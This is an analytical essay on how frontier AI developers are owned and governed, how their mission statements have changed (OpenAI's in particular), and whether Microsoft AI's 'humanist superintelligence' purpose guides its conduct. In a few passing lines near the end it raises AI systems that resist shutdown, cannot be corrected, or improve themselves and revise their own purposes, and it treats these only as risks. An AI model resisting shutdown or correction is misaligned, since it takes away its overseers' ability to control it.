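# Whether frontier AI development needs a clear purpose, and who decides between public good, profit and national interest

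## Who builds frontier AI, who owns it and what the owners say it is for

Frontier AI developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability, and there are only a handful of them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Microsoft, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also train large models. All are businesses or parts of businesses, but many describe their work in terms that businesses seldom use. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or better.

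Investors have put very large sums into these companies and expect a return. Governments want the same models for security and economic advantage. How much the work costs and who elects the board strongly affect whether a company in that position can be guided by a mission statement about humanity.

### What the work costs

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers. In training, thousands of specialised chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months, first by making the program predict text and later by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Once training ends, the developer runs the model for customers, and every answer uses more chip time and electricity. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". The developer has to pay for training before it can sell the model. Because rivals keep releasing better models, a developer that stops training soon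 has little that customers will pay extra for.

In the six months to June 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, which American law requires before a company offers shares to the public.

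Sales have only recently begun to cover computing costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates from the company's filing that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Investors supplied the rest. A single funding round in May 2026 raised $65 billion, more than sixteen times the cash generated by the company's operations in that half-year. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, surpassing the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a listing, at a time when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026).

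OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to finance larger-scale research, with a cap on what investors could earn. In October 2025 it exchanged the capped stakes for ordinary shares. OpenAI defended this change as a way to "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission", and said that a stake of more than $100 billion in the business would make its nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world.

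That stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Anthropic alone has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years, so even one of the world's largest endowments would cover little more than a quarter of one developer's commitments. This endowment also consists mostly of shares in an AI company, so its value depends on that company's commercial success. This suggests that a developer trying to keep up with Anthropic at the present pace needs investors, unless a government or a very rich parent company pays, though it doesn't prove that AI research in general needs them.

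Tully counts $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's computing contracts, and the company owes about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn, who counts the chip leases differently, arrives at up to $750 billion. Most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors. A developer with fixed bills and customers who can leave has a constant reason to release its next model soon, whatever its mission and however public-spirited its shareholders are.

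The suppliers, investors and rivals are often the same firms. Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, trains its own models and sells computing to Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic, owns shares in it and rents data centres to it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also supplies Anthropic.

### How a company is governed

A company raises money by selling shares. A share normally carries a claim on part of the profits and a vote, but the two can be separated. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Who can replace a company's leadership therefore depends mostly on who elects its board.

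Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, which in an ordinary American company means the company and its shareholders. The law does not require them to maximize profit each quarter, and they may delay a product or give money away if they can offer a sensible business reason.

Founders who want to raise money from outsiders without giving up control can issue several classes of shares, some with many votes and some with few or none. This used to be unusual. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

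SpaceX is an extreme example of such an arrangement, since Musk held 85% of the votes before the listing. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, Musk controls the Class B shares, which elect a majority of the board. Only a vote of those shares can remove him as chief executive or chair, so nobody else can dismiss him, as Fortune (2026) pointed out before the listing. SpaceX is a "controlled company", the stock exchanges' term for a business in which one holder or group has most of the votes. Exchanges excuse such companies from some of their rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent of management. Anthropic is also a controlled company, but a group of seven founders holds the votes.

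A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, nobody may take its surplus as private profit, and in the United States a state's attorney general can go to court if the directors breach that duty. A charity can also own shares in a business and hold the right to appoint and remove the business's directors, an arrangement lawyers call nonprofit control. OpenAI has this structure, on terms its leaders settled after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

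A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between an ordinary company and a charity. It has shareholders and may make as much profit as it can, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit written into the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this duty in almost the same words, but does not specify how much weight each interest should get.

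A public-benefit purpose isn't permanent, because whoever has enough votes to write it into a company's charter can usually get enough to remove it. xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, with the purpose "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended its charter again and dropped the status without announcing it. A year later, its lawyers were still describing it in court as a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

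### The main developers

The table shows who controls seven of these developers and what each says its purpose is. The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are based on company documents from 2025 and 2026. Those for Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and DeepSeek describe the situation in 2025.

| Developer | Legal form | Who can replace the leadership | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Our structure* | PBC under nonprofit control | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, which appoints every director | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
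| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The board; trustees without a financial stake elect most of it, and the founders have the deciding vote on the rest | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google, a for-profit company under Alphabet | Alphabet's board; Google's two founders hold about half the votes | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" |
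| Microsoft AI | Division of Microsoft, a for-profit company | Microsoft's board, which shareholders elect at one vote a share | Microsoft's own: "empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more" |
| Meta | For-profit company | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, who holds most of the votes | "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Musk | SpaceX's own: "understand the true nature of the universe", among other aims |
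| DeepSeek | For-profit company, privately held | Liang Wenfeng, founder and controlling owner | "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" |

One cell in the table needs a qualification. OpenAI correctly states that its Foundation can replace the directors of the business at any time, but others may also be able to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, describes the nonprofit's right to hire directors as exclusive and its right to fire them as non-exclusive.

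None of the seven purposes in the last column mentions profit or a country. SpaceX's includes making life "multiplanetary" and carrying "the light of consciousness to the stars", according to the prospectus as quoted by Fortune (2026). Yet investors own all or part of every company in the table, and every company operates under a government with views about what its models should be used for. In the third column, Microsoft is the only company whose ordinary shareholders elect the board without a founder, a trust or a charity in a dominant position. Several of the purposes refer to humanity, but humanity as a whole has no vote at any of the companies.

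### Three aims and one model

These companies face three competing aims: public benefit, shareholder return and national interest. Public benefit is good done for people in general, including those who are neither owners nor customers. Shareholder return is what the owners earn on their investment. National interest is whatever a government believes will advance its country's security, wealth or influence. Governments can press it without owning shares, through purchases, regulation and bans. Some advocates of the national interest also hold oversight roles at the companies. OpenAI's directors include a retired US Army general, Paul Nakasone, and one of Anthropic's trustees, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank.

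The same work often serves the public good, profit and the national interest. A model that helps doctors find tumours is good for patients, for sales and for the country where it is made. A hypothetical case shows how these aims can conflict.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If it sells the model now, it will make a profit of $10 billion, but there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model for an attack that costs outsiders $2 trillion. The expected loss to outsiders is therefore $20 billion. Spending six months on better safeguards would cut the chance of an attack to 0.1% and the expected loss to $2 billion, but rivals would take customers in the meantime and profit would fall to $6 billion. After an attack, courts could make the company pay no more than $100 billion, because paying that much would bankrupt it.

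For the shareholders, selling now is worth $9 billion ($10 billion less an expected $1 billion in damages) and waiting is worth $5.9 billion, so they should want to sell now. With outsiders' losses counted in full, selling now is worth minus $10 billion and waiting plus $4 billion. Someone who cared about the public at large would therefore wait, unless users stood to gain more than $14 billion, beyond what they pay, from having the model six months sooner. Users might gain that much, so people who agree that the aim is public benefit can still disagree about whether to wait. The government sees a tool for breaking into other countries' computers and protecting its own. It would like the model today, with or without safeguards, and would rather nobody else had it, so it advises handing the model to the security services and selling it to no one.

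The three aims therefore lead to three different decisions, though changing the assumptions can remove the differences. If the company had to pay for all the damage it caused, and could, the calculation for shareholders would give the same result as the one for the public, and a mission statement would add little. Real developers cannot pay for a catastrophe of that size, and their estimates of its probability are far less precise than 1% and 0.1%.

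The people who run frontier AI companies must choose between public good, profit and national interest. Their charter includes a statement about humanity, investors have paid for their chips, and government officials call them. Does the statement in the charter change what they do? Who decides when the three aims conflict?

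## What counts as a clear purpose

An organisation's purpose is the reason it exists. A hospital's purpose is to make sick people better. Opening a heart unit by next spring is a goal, specialising in hearts is a strategy, kindness is a value, and the line on the side of its ambulances is a slogan. Organisations print all of these under the heading "our mission", so readers can't tell from the heading whether the text below it could be used to settle a decision.

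The easiest mistake for AI developers is to treat a technical goal, building AGI, as their purpose. One way to tell the goal from the purpose is to ask whether the organisation would have succeeded if someone else had built it. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by legal scholars, economists and former OpenAI employees, relies on this distinction: "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." If the purpose is for AGI to turn out well, a rival's success in building it might serve that purpose rather than mean that OpenAI had failed.

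OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. That is a strategy, since it rests on a prediction that could prove wrong while the purpose stayed the same. The Charter's four headings (broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation) are more like a list of values. Leadership and cooperation will sometimes conflict, and the list doesn't rank them, apart from a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI.

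A slogan can have exactly the same words as a purpose. The difference is whether anybody has to consult them before deciding.

### Four tests

How far a purpose can guide choices depends on four things:

1. It rules out some options that the organisation would otherwise be tempted to take.
2. When it conflicts with another aim, such as profit, people can tell which should win.
3. An identifiable person or body decides what it means when people disagree.
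4. Changing it is difficult, and outsiders can see the change.

Temptation matters because a purpose doesn't affect a board's decisions if it only rules out things the board would never consider, such as exterminating humanity. In the earlier example of a model that finds flaws in software, "benefit humanity" would give directors a reason to wait if they thought an immediate sale would harm the public. But they would have to estimate the harm themselves, and directors who hoped to sell could choose a low estimate, so who interprets the purpose may matter more than how it is worded.

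A purpose should be open to change, since founders can be wrong about what will help. But if the people it restrains can quietly rewrite it, it restrains them only while they agree with it.

### Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft

Anthropic's purpose under its charter is to serve "the long-term benefit of humanity" through the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI. Because of "long-term", a director can't defend a harmful product by pointing to quick gains. "Responsible" excludes less, since no company would describe its own plans as irresponsible. The charter also names an activity, development, while OpenAI's mission names an outcome. If Anthropic's directors concluded that the world would be better off if nobody trained larger models, the benefit of humanity would be a reason to stop, but the word "development" would be a reason to continue in some form.

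The wording doesn't rank this purpose against profit, and directors must balance the two without being told how much weight to give each. But it is clear that the board interprets the purpose, and trustees elect most of the board's members. A change to the purpose would appear in the company's public filings.

xAI's registered purpose is harder to pin down. The Future of Life Institute gives it as "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". The promise of a "material positive impact" in xAI's Nevada filing is probably the legal text. Neither excludes much. A discovery that let any student make a dangerous virus would deepen human understanding, and a bakery could adopt the promise of a positive impact without altering a word.

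Nevada law added more than the wording did. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, it required an outside assessment and a public report every year. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, while Delaware's attorney general cannot. These obligations ended for xAI when it gave up its benefit corporation status. The change was on the public record, but the press reported it only a year later, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

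Microsoft's mission is to "empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more". This excludes almost nothing that Microsoft could sell, since every customer, even a criminal one, is a person or an organisation. The mission also doesn't rank its aims, and management can interpret or reword it. This is a small defect in an ordinary company, whose directors already know to serve the company and its shareholders when aims conflict. Vagueness matters more at a company that claims to put something else first, because its directors need a mission that specifies what that is.

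### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

OpenAI has stated its mission in its tax returns, its certificate of incorporation and its Charter, and the three don't match. The tax returns have attracted the most attention. An American charity must describe its mission in a public return each year, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use that description to judge whether the charity should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. The table omits years without changes.

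| Return for | What OpenAI added | What OpenAI dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; build AI in a larger community and "openly share our plans and capabilities" | (first version) |
| 2018 | Nothing | The larger community and the open sharing |
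| 2020 | Nothing of substance | "as a whole" |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; deploy it responsibly | Helping the world build safe AI, which OpenAI would now develop itself |
| 2022 | "safely", before "benefits humanity" | Nothing |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Everything else, including "safely", the phrase about financial return and the wide and even spread of benefits |

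"Safely" therefore appeared in only two returns, those for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly reports that every earlier filing contained the word, although each did mention safe AI in the mission. There were six versions of the mission, so it changed five times, not six. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return in November 2025, three weeks after the company completed its restructuring.

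The timing alarmed Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits are held accountable. He reads the deletions as a sign that the company now puts profit ahead of safe products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He also argues that if the mission doesn't mention safety, it will be hard to hold the boards of the charity and the business accountable for it. OpenAI's position, which Gioino quotes, is that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal".

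The phrase about financial return is weak evidence for Ebrahim's reading. OpenAI kept it in its tax returns for 2019 to 2023, after creating a for-profit subsidiary and while taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. The phrase was arguably true of the charity itself, which had no investors, but it didn't stop the business from seeking a return, so deleting it can't have removed much of a restraint. OpenAI also still used the word "safely" further down its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, where it explained that it created its safety committee because of the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity".

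### What the certificate and the Charter require

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes its 2015 certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. OpenAI's stated purpose in the certificate was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source" it, meaning publish it for anyone to use, "when applicable". The certificate also ruled out private gain. It did not mention safety, AGI or humanity.

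OpenAI replaced this text in April 2020 and dropped the commitment to open source. The new purpose was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research. The corporation "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology.

The sentence in OpenAI's 2024 tax return had thus been in its certificate for more than four years. The central legal statement of the mission never contained "safely", so the word could not have been removed from it in 2024, and a secondary clause still includes the word. This weakens the more dramatic accounts of the removal. But Ebrahim's point about accountability is still partly right, because "may also" permits the directors to work on safety without obliging them to.

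But the mission has changed too. OpenAI (2025), in a letter to California's attorney general, wrote that its founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also dates that mission to 2015, but the 2015 certificate does not contain those words. What OpenAI later removed from the certificate was important. In 2016 the company had told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

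*Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a coalition of Californian nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, argues that the 2020 change of purpose was illegal because OpenAI then used assets given for the old purpose to pursue the new one. The petitioners blame the pursuit of profit, but concede there is reason to worry about open-source AI. California's attorney general later left the 2020 wording in place.

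In both the returns and the certificate, OpenAI mostly dropped phrases that could have ruled out some course of action. Both a company and outsiders can check whether it has published its software, but they can't check in the same way whether AGI will benefit all of humanity. There may have been good reasons for the cuts, since a concrete promise about openness can become dangerous as the technology improves, but they made the mission much harder to break.

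The certificate matters more than the tax return because it limits what the charity's directors may lawfully do. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general, whom the state's voters elect, represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

OpenAI's business must have the same mission as the charity. Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the business needs the charity's written approval to change that mission, and the charity must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The memorandum doesn't expressly give the attorney general a veto. It also doesn't list a change to the charity's own certificate among the events that require this notice, though OpenAI has promised to give Delaware advance notice of significant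 governance changes.

The directors of OpenAI's business may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. In other decisions, they may weigh it against shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes the rule but regrets that it doesn't explicitly cover other decisions where commerce and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. The mission's narrower priority is better evidence for Ebrahim's worry about profit than the edit to the tax return, because the mission came first in every kind of decision under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019.

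The Charter has the least certain status. It still commits OpenAI to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". In 2019 investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes. California now requires the business to publish the Charter, and Delaware requires it to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's promises would legally bind the business only if they were in its certificate, and they aren't. The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI ignored the Charter, because the company promised them it would meet the states' requirements.

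### Should a chatbot carry advertising?

Suppose a developer offers a free chatbot to hundreds of millions of people and is considering selling advertisements beside the answers. The revenue would pay for free access, including for people who can't afford a subscription. Advertising would also give the company a reason to keep users chatting longer and to soften criticism of its advertisers' products. This is an ordinary choice for a consumer business, and a clear purpose should influence it.

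| Wording | Advertising | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's certificate, 2015 | Open | The technology must benefit the public, and free access might |
| OpenAI's tax returns, 2016–2023 | Depends on the motive | A need for revenue is a bad reason; spreading benefits "widely and evenly" is a good one |
| OpenAI's Charter | Leans against | OpenAI promises to minimise conflicts of interest "that could compromise broad benefit" |
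| OpenAI's present mission | Says nothing | It concerns AGI, and the chatbot is a product sold on the way there |
| Anthropic's charter purpose | Permitted if responsible | The board decides what is responsible |
| xAI's reported purposes | Say nothing | Advertising has little to do with the universe, and its net effect on society is debatable |
| Microsoft's mission | Permitted | Advertisers are organisations that want to achieve more |

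None of these wordings forbids advertising. The old tax wording comes closest to a useful answer, because directors would have to explain why they wanted the money. The Charter's clause also gives some reason against advertising, since a company paid by advertisers has a conflict of interest with the user asking a question. But a director could reply that advertising makes the benefit broader, and nothing in the Charter would disprove that.

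At OpenAI the answer may depend less on the mission than on how the directors classify the decision. If they treat advertising as an ordinary commercial matter, they may count the revenue in its favour. If the advertising system learns to show gambling offers to people who sound desperate late at night, and the directors class that as a safety issue, they may not count the revenue at all. Little besides the board's opinion determines which classification applies. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the discretion that OpenAI and Anthropic have granted their boards as "outsized".

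More detail would make a purpose clearer. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* proposes that OpenAI define in its business's charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. A purpose such as "to give each person the answer that serves that person best" would rule out payment for a favourable mention, but people could still argue about whether it allowed a clearly labelled banner ad. Excluding the banner too would require a flat rule against advertising. That rule would be easy to check, but the company might one day be unable to afford to serve people who pay nothing. Its directors would then have to abandon those users or rewrite the rule.

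## The argument that developers need a stated purpose

A purpose can be worth having even if it doesn't settle every question about advertising. Some people in the industry think developers should decide what their AI is for before they decide how powerful to make it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, makes this case in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). The essay announced a new team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance.

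Suleyman asks "what kind of AI does the world really want?" He thinks people in the field spend too much time debating what AI can do and when, and too little debating what they want from it. He argues that technology exists to advance human civilisation and help everyone live happier, healthier lives, and that we should reject any technology that doesn't. In his view, superintelligence pursued for its own sake would be a "directionless technological goal".

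He then derives limits on design from this answer. If AI exists to serve people, it has to remain under their control. A system that keeps improving itself is hard to control, and Suleyman admits that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee its safety. He therefore wants systems with limited autonomy that mostly specialise in particular fields. His examples are a personal AI companion and systems for medicine and clean energy. He puts avoiding harm ahead of accelerating progress. A later version, Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), adds that systems able to endlessly improve and adapt their own purposes "must be avoided at all costs".

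The step from serving people to building specialised systems depends on such systems being able to deliver most of the benefit. Suleyman's evidence comes from medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models, which can be general-purpose. If the best medical system needs a powerful general model, choosing medicine as the goal doesn't avoid the risks of building that model.

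*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, supports Suleyman's assumption on other grounds. It compares AI with animals, whose abilities differ in kind as well as degree, and argues that more intelligence overall isn't always more useful, because usefulness depends on which abilities a task requires. On this view, someone who promises that superintelligence will fix the climate should have to explain which missing ability is delaying the work.

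### Who else wants a purpose

People outside the companies have made similar demands. The Luxembourg Declaration, a humanist statement on AI, bases AI governance on human rights. International Policy Digest contrasts it with profit-first approaches and authoritarian ones that subordinate technology to political control. According to The Deep View, a coalition's Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for AI that does not "enfeeble" its users or shield companies from liability. *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It*, on a Malaysian consumer organisation's website, suggests allowing new data centres only if a clear share of their output goes to good public use. It also describes a possible citizens' assembly that would decide which problems publicly owned computers should work on.

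Suleyman wants developers to adopt a better purpose, while most of the outside proposals would have the public set one or have the courts hold companies responsible for the results. Someone could agree with Suleyman about what technology is for and still not want Microsoft to decide whether it has succeeded.

Nobody in this group sets out the case for a stated purpose as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

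1. General-purpose AI doesn't determine what people will use it for.
2. Unless a developer states a purpose, revenue and rivalry will set the direction of its work.
3. A stated purpose changes what the developer does.
4. The changed choices are better for the public.

### Does the developer choose the use?

A model that writes software can write a hospital's booking system or a program that steals the hospital's records. Nothing in the model determines which one it writes, so people have to choose.

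A developer has a large influence on how people use its model, even though it can't supervise what each of its millions of customers does. It decides how long an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) may work before asking permission, whose instructions the model follows when a business and its user disagree, and which requests the model refuses. These decisions make some uses easier and others harder for every customer. Customers may still choose what they use the model for, as they do with electricity, but a power company doesn't need a view on what electricity is for because it decides far less about how people use it.

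### Is revenue a bad guide?

Suleyman writes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, which he calls a "collective action problem". A careful developer falls behind careless ones, and no developer can fix that alone. Long computing contracts like Anthropic's add to the pressure to move quickly.

An economist might reply that revenue is a good guide, because people pay for what they find useful. If a farmers' cooperative buys access to a model, its payment may be better evidence of benefit than a chief executive's opinion about what is good for civilisation. A single aim also makes managers easier to hold to account, as the economist Michael Jensen argued.

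Revenue is a poor guide, though, to the interests of people who can't pay and people who bear the damage, like the outsiders in the earlier example of a model that finds software flaws. Revenue therefore needs some correction, but liability law could provide part of it without depending on anyone's sincerity. This premise is true of many developers at present, but it doesn't show that a stated purpose is necessary. The case for one is strongest where the law is weak or slow, or where the damage would exceed what any company could pay.

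### Can words outweigh incentives?

A purpose as vague as "benefit humanity" may change nothing, since almost any useful product benefits someone.

That objection applies to only some wordings. Suppose engineers find that an agent completes 85% of its tasks if it may restart itself after a failure, and 70% if a person must approve each restart. "Benefit humanity" supports both designs, since finished tasks and supervision are both useful. Suleyman's version puts human control before speed, so it supports requiring approval. It also makes clear that the company would accept 15 fewer completed tasks in every hundred to keep that control.

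Suleyman's essay does less well on the other tests of a clear purpose. He asks who should assess whether superintelligence will do more good than harm, and who should judge whether developers are serving humanity, but he doesn't name anybody. The essay also isn't part of Microsoft's charter, so the company could drop the essay's commitments without asking shareholders or a regulator.

Incentives are the harder problem, because even a precise purpose has to compete with sales targets, share prices and the fear of falling behind. A reader who shared Suleyman's essay on the internet forum LessWrong, under the title *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, expected some people to accuse Suleyman of "safety washing", or talking about safety to improve the company's image. The reader thought the essay was an honest attempt to grapple with the future. It may well be, but an honest executive can still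 be overruled for financial reasons.

Companies do sometimes give up revenue for the sake of a stated purpose. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling cigarettes, a business worth billions of dollars, because it had committed itself to promoting health. We can't infer from one famous case how often this happens. The decision was also easier for CVS than a similar one would be for a frontier AI developer, because a pharmacy has many other products to sell. An AI company that decided its most capable model was too dangerous to release might be giving up its main source of future income.

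### Research on purpose and performance

The CVS example comes from *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019), one of the largest studies of whether purpose makes a difference to companies. The study used 456,666 survey responses collected from 2006 to 2011 from employees at 429 publicly traded companies. The companies had all applied for a place on *Fortune*'s list of the best employers in the United States, so they probably treated their staff better than average.

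To measure purpose, the researchers averaged employees' ratings of four statements, including "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job", on a scale from one (almost always untrue) to five (almost always true). Companies whose employees had a stronger sense of purpose did not perform better financially.

The researchers then looked at which answers across the survey tended to go together. Purpose appeared in two combinations. In one, employees found their work meaningful and enjoyed their colleagues' company. In the other, they found it meaningful and thought management had a clear view of where the organisation was going and made its expectations clear. Only the combination of purpose and clarity was associated with better results. Moving from the bottom tenth of companies to the top tenth on this measure was associated with a 3.8% increase in return on assets, which is operating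 profit as a share of everything the company owns. A portfolio of shares in the high-scoring companies earned up to 7.6% a year more than expected for its level of risk.

Gartenberg and colleagues do not claim that purpose and clarity caused the better results. They did not assign clear purposes to companies at random, and success might make employees feel that their work is meaningful and their managers know what they are doing. Once the researchers accounted for the previous year's return on assets, the link with this year's return disappeared for companies as a whole, though a smaller link with stock market value remained.

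They have a decent reply, because the link came entirely from middle managers and salaried professionals. If good results were producing the warm feelings, the link should be strongest among senior executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most directly on results, but the researchers found no link there. Competent management could still explain both the clarity and the profits. The questions about clarity are close to asking whether a company has competent managers, who would probably raise profits whatever its purpose.

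A more basic difficulty for the argument about AI developers is that it concerns what developers state, while the study measured what employees believed. The researchers used a survey because earlier research had found that the values companies advertise on their websites are "cheap talk" and don't predict results. ProMarket (2021), summarising this work, also notes that the sense of purpose weakens further down the hierarchy. A chief executive's inspiring essay might therefore change very little unless managers turn it into instructions that engineers can follow.

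Government agencies are another comparison, since they can't default to profit when their goals are unclear. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal Ambiguity and Organizational Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies*, estimated how vague agencies' goals were, partly from how many goals each agency had and how many of its performance measures tracked something other than results. Employees of agencies with vaguer goals generally rated their agencies lower on things like productivity and quality of work. This doesn't establish cause either, because difficult work may make it harder both to define goals and to achieve them.

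Neither study measured benefit to the public. One measured employees' beliefs and companies' financial results, and the other relied on employees' opinions of their agency. A casino whose staff loved their work and knew exactly what to do could score well on purpose and clarity. The financial study also can't show whether a developer will keep to its purpose when that costs money, which is what matters for AI. It examined whether purpose is linked to higher profits, and if a clear purpose raises profits, shareholders will want one anyway.

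The research therefore gives modest support to a conditional version of the premise. A purpose may change an organisation if the people doing the work believe in it and their managers make clear what it requires, so stating the purpose is at most the first step.

### Would the public be better off?

A purpose could change a company's conduct for the worse. Critics argue that a grand mission gives developers an excuse to race, and even a modest mission can be mistaken. If Microsoft held back a general model to focus on specialised systems, patients might wait longer for a treatment that only the general model would have found.

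Suleyman's purpose centres on human control, but some humans will have more control than others. An AI system that always obeys people will also obey an employer who wants to spy on staff. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct for its models ranks the code itself first, then the policies of the "operators" who build products with the models, then users' preferences. "Humans in control" can mean, in practice, that a company's IT department is in control, because a business that deploys a model ranks above its users and below Microsoft, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*.

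Suleyman could reply that control is worth having even if the wrong people sometimes exercise it. People can sue or regulate a bad employer, but they may have no way to correct an AI system that resists shutdown. Yang (2026) reports in *微软 AI 行为准则* ("Microsoft's AI code of conduct") that the draft also contains safety limits that neither operators nor users can override, covering weapons of mass harm, the safety of children and large-scale manipulation. The risk of an AI system that people can't correct is a good reason to want controllable ones, but it doesn't show that controllable systems will serve the public, which depends on who gives the instructions and what the law lets them do.

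Some people also reject Suleyman's view of whose interests count. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic worried that he would use "humans matter more than AI" to dismiss every ethical concern about how people treat digital minds. Suleyman has since said he would consider giving AI models rights if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). If he saw such evidence, his company would need a different purpose, or at least a different ranking of human and AI interests.

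### What Microsoft AI has done since the essay

Suleyman's team is a useful test of the argument because he published its purpose at the start, and the team has since released models and drafted rules. If the purpose matters, some of the team's decisions should be hard to explain without it.

Microsoft AI's models are reasonable things to sell, but a company with no opinion about the purpose of technology would probably sell them too. By September 2026, the latest models listed on its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page were for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription. None was specifically for medicine or energy, though a talking companion could use the speech model. Microsoft AI's website had the words "Humanist Superintelligence" at the top, above praise from an executive at WPP, the advertising group, for the accuracy of text in generated images.

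The models also don't look much like the specialised systems in the essay. In its recruitment material, Microsoft AI says the team's mission is to build the "safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". Safety and capability can conflict, and the phrase doesn't specify which takes priority.

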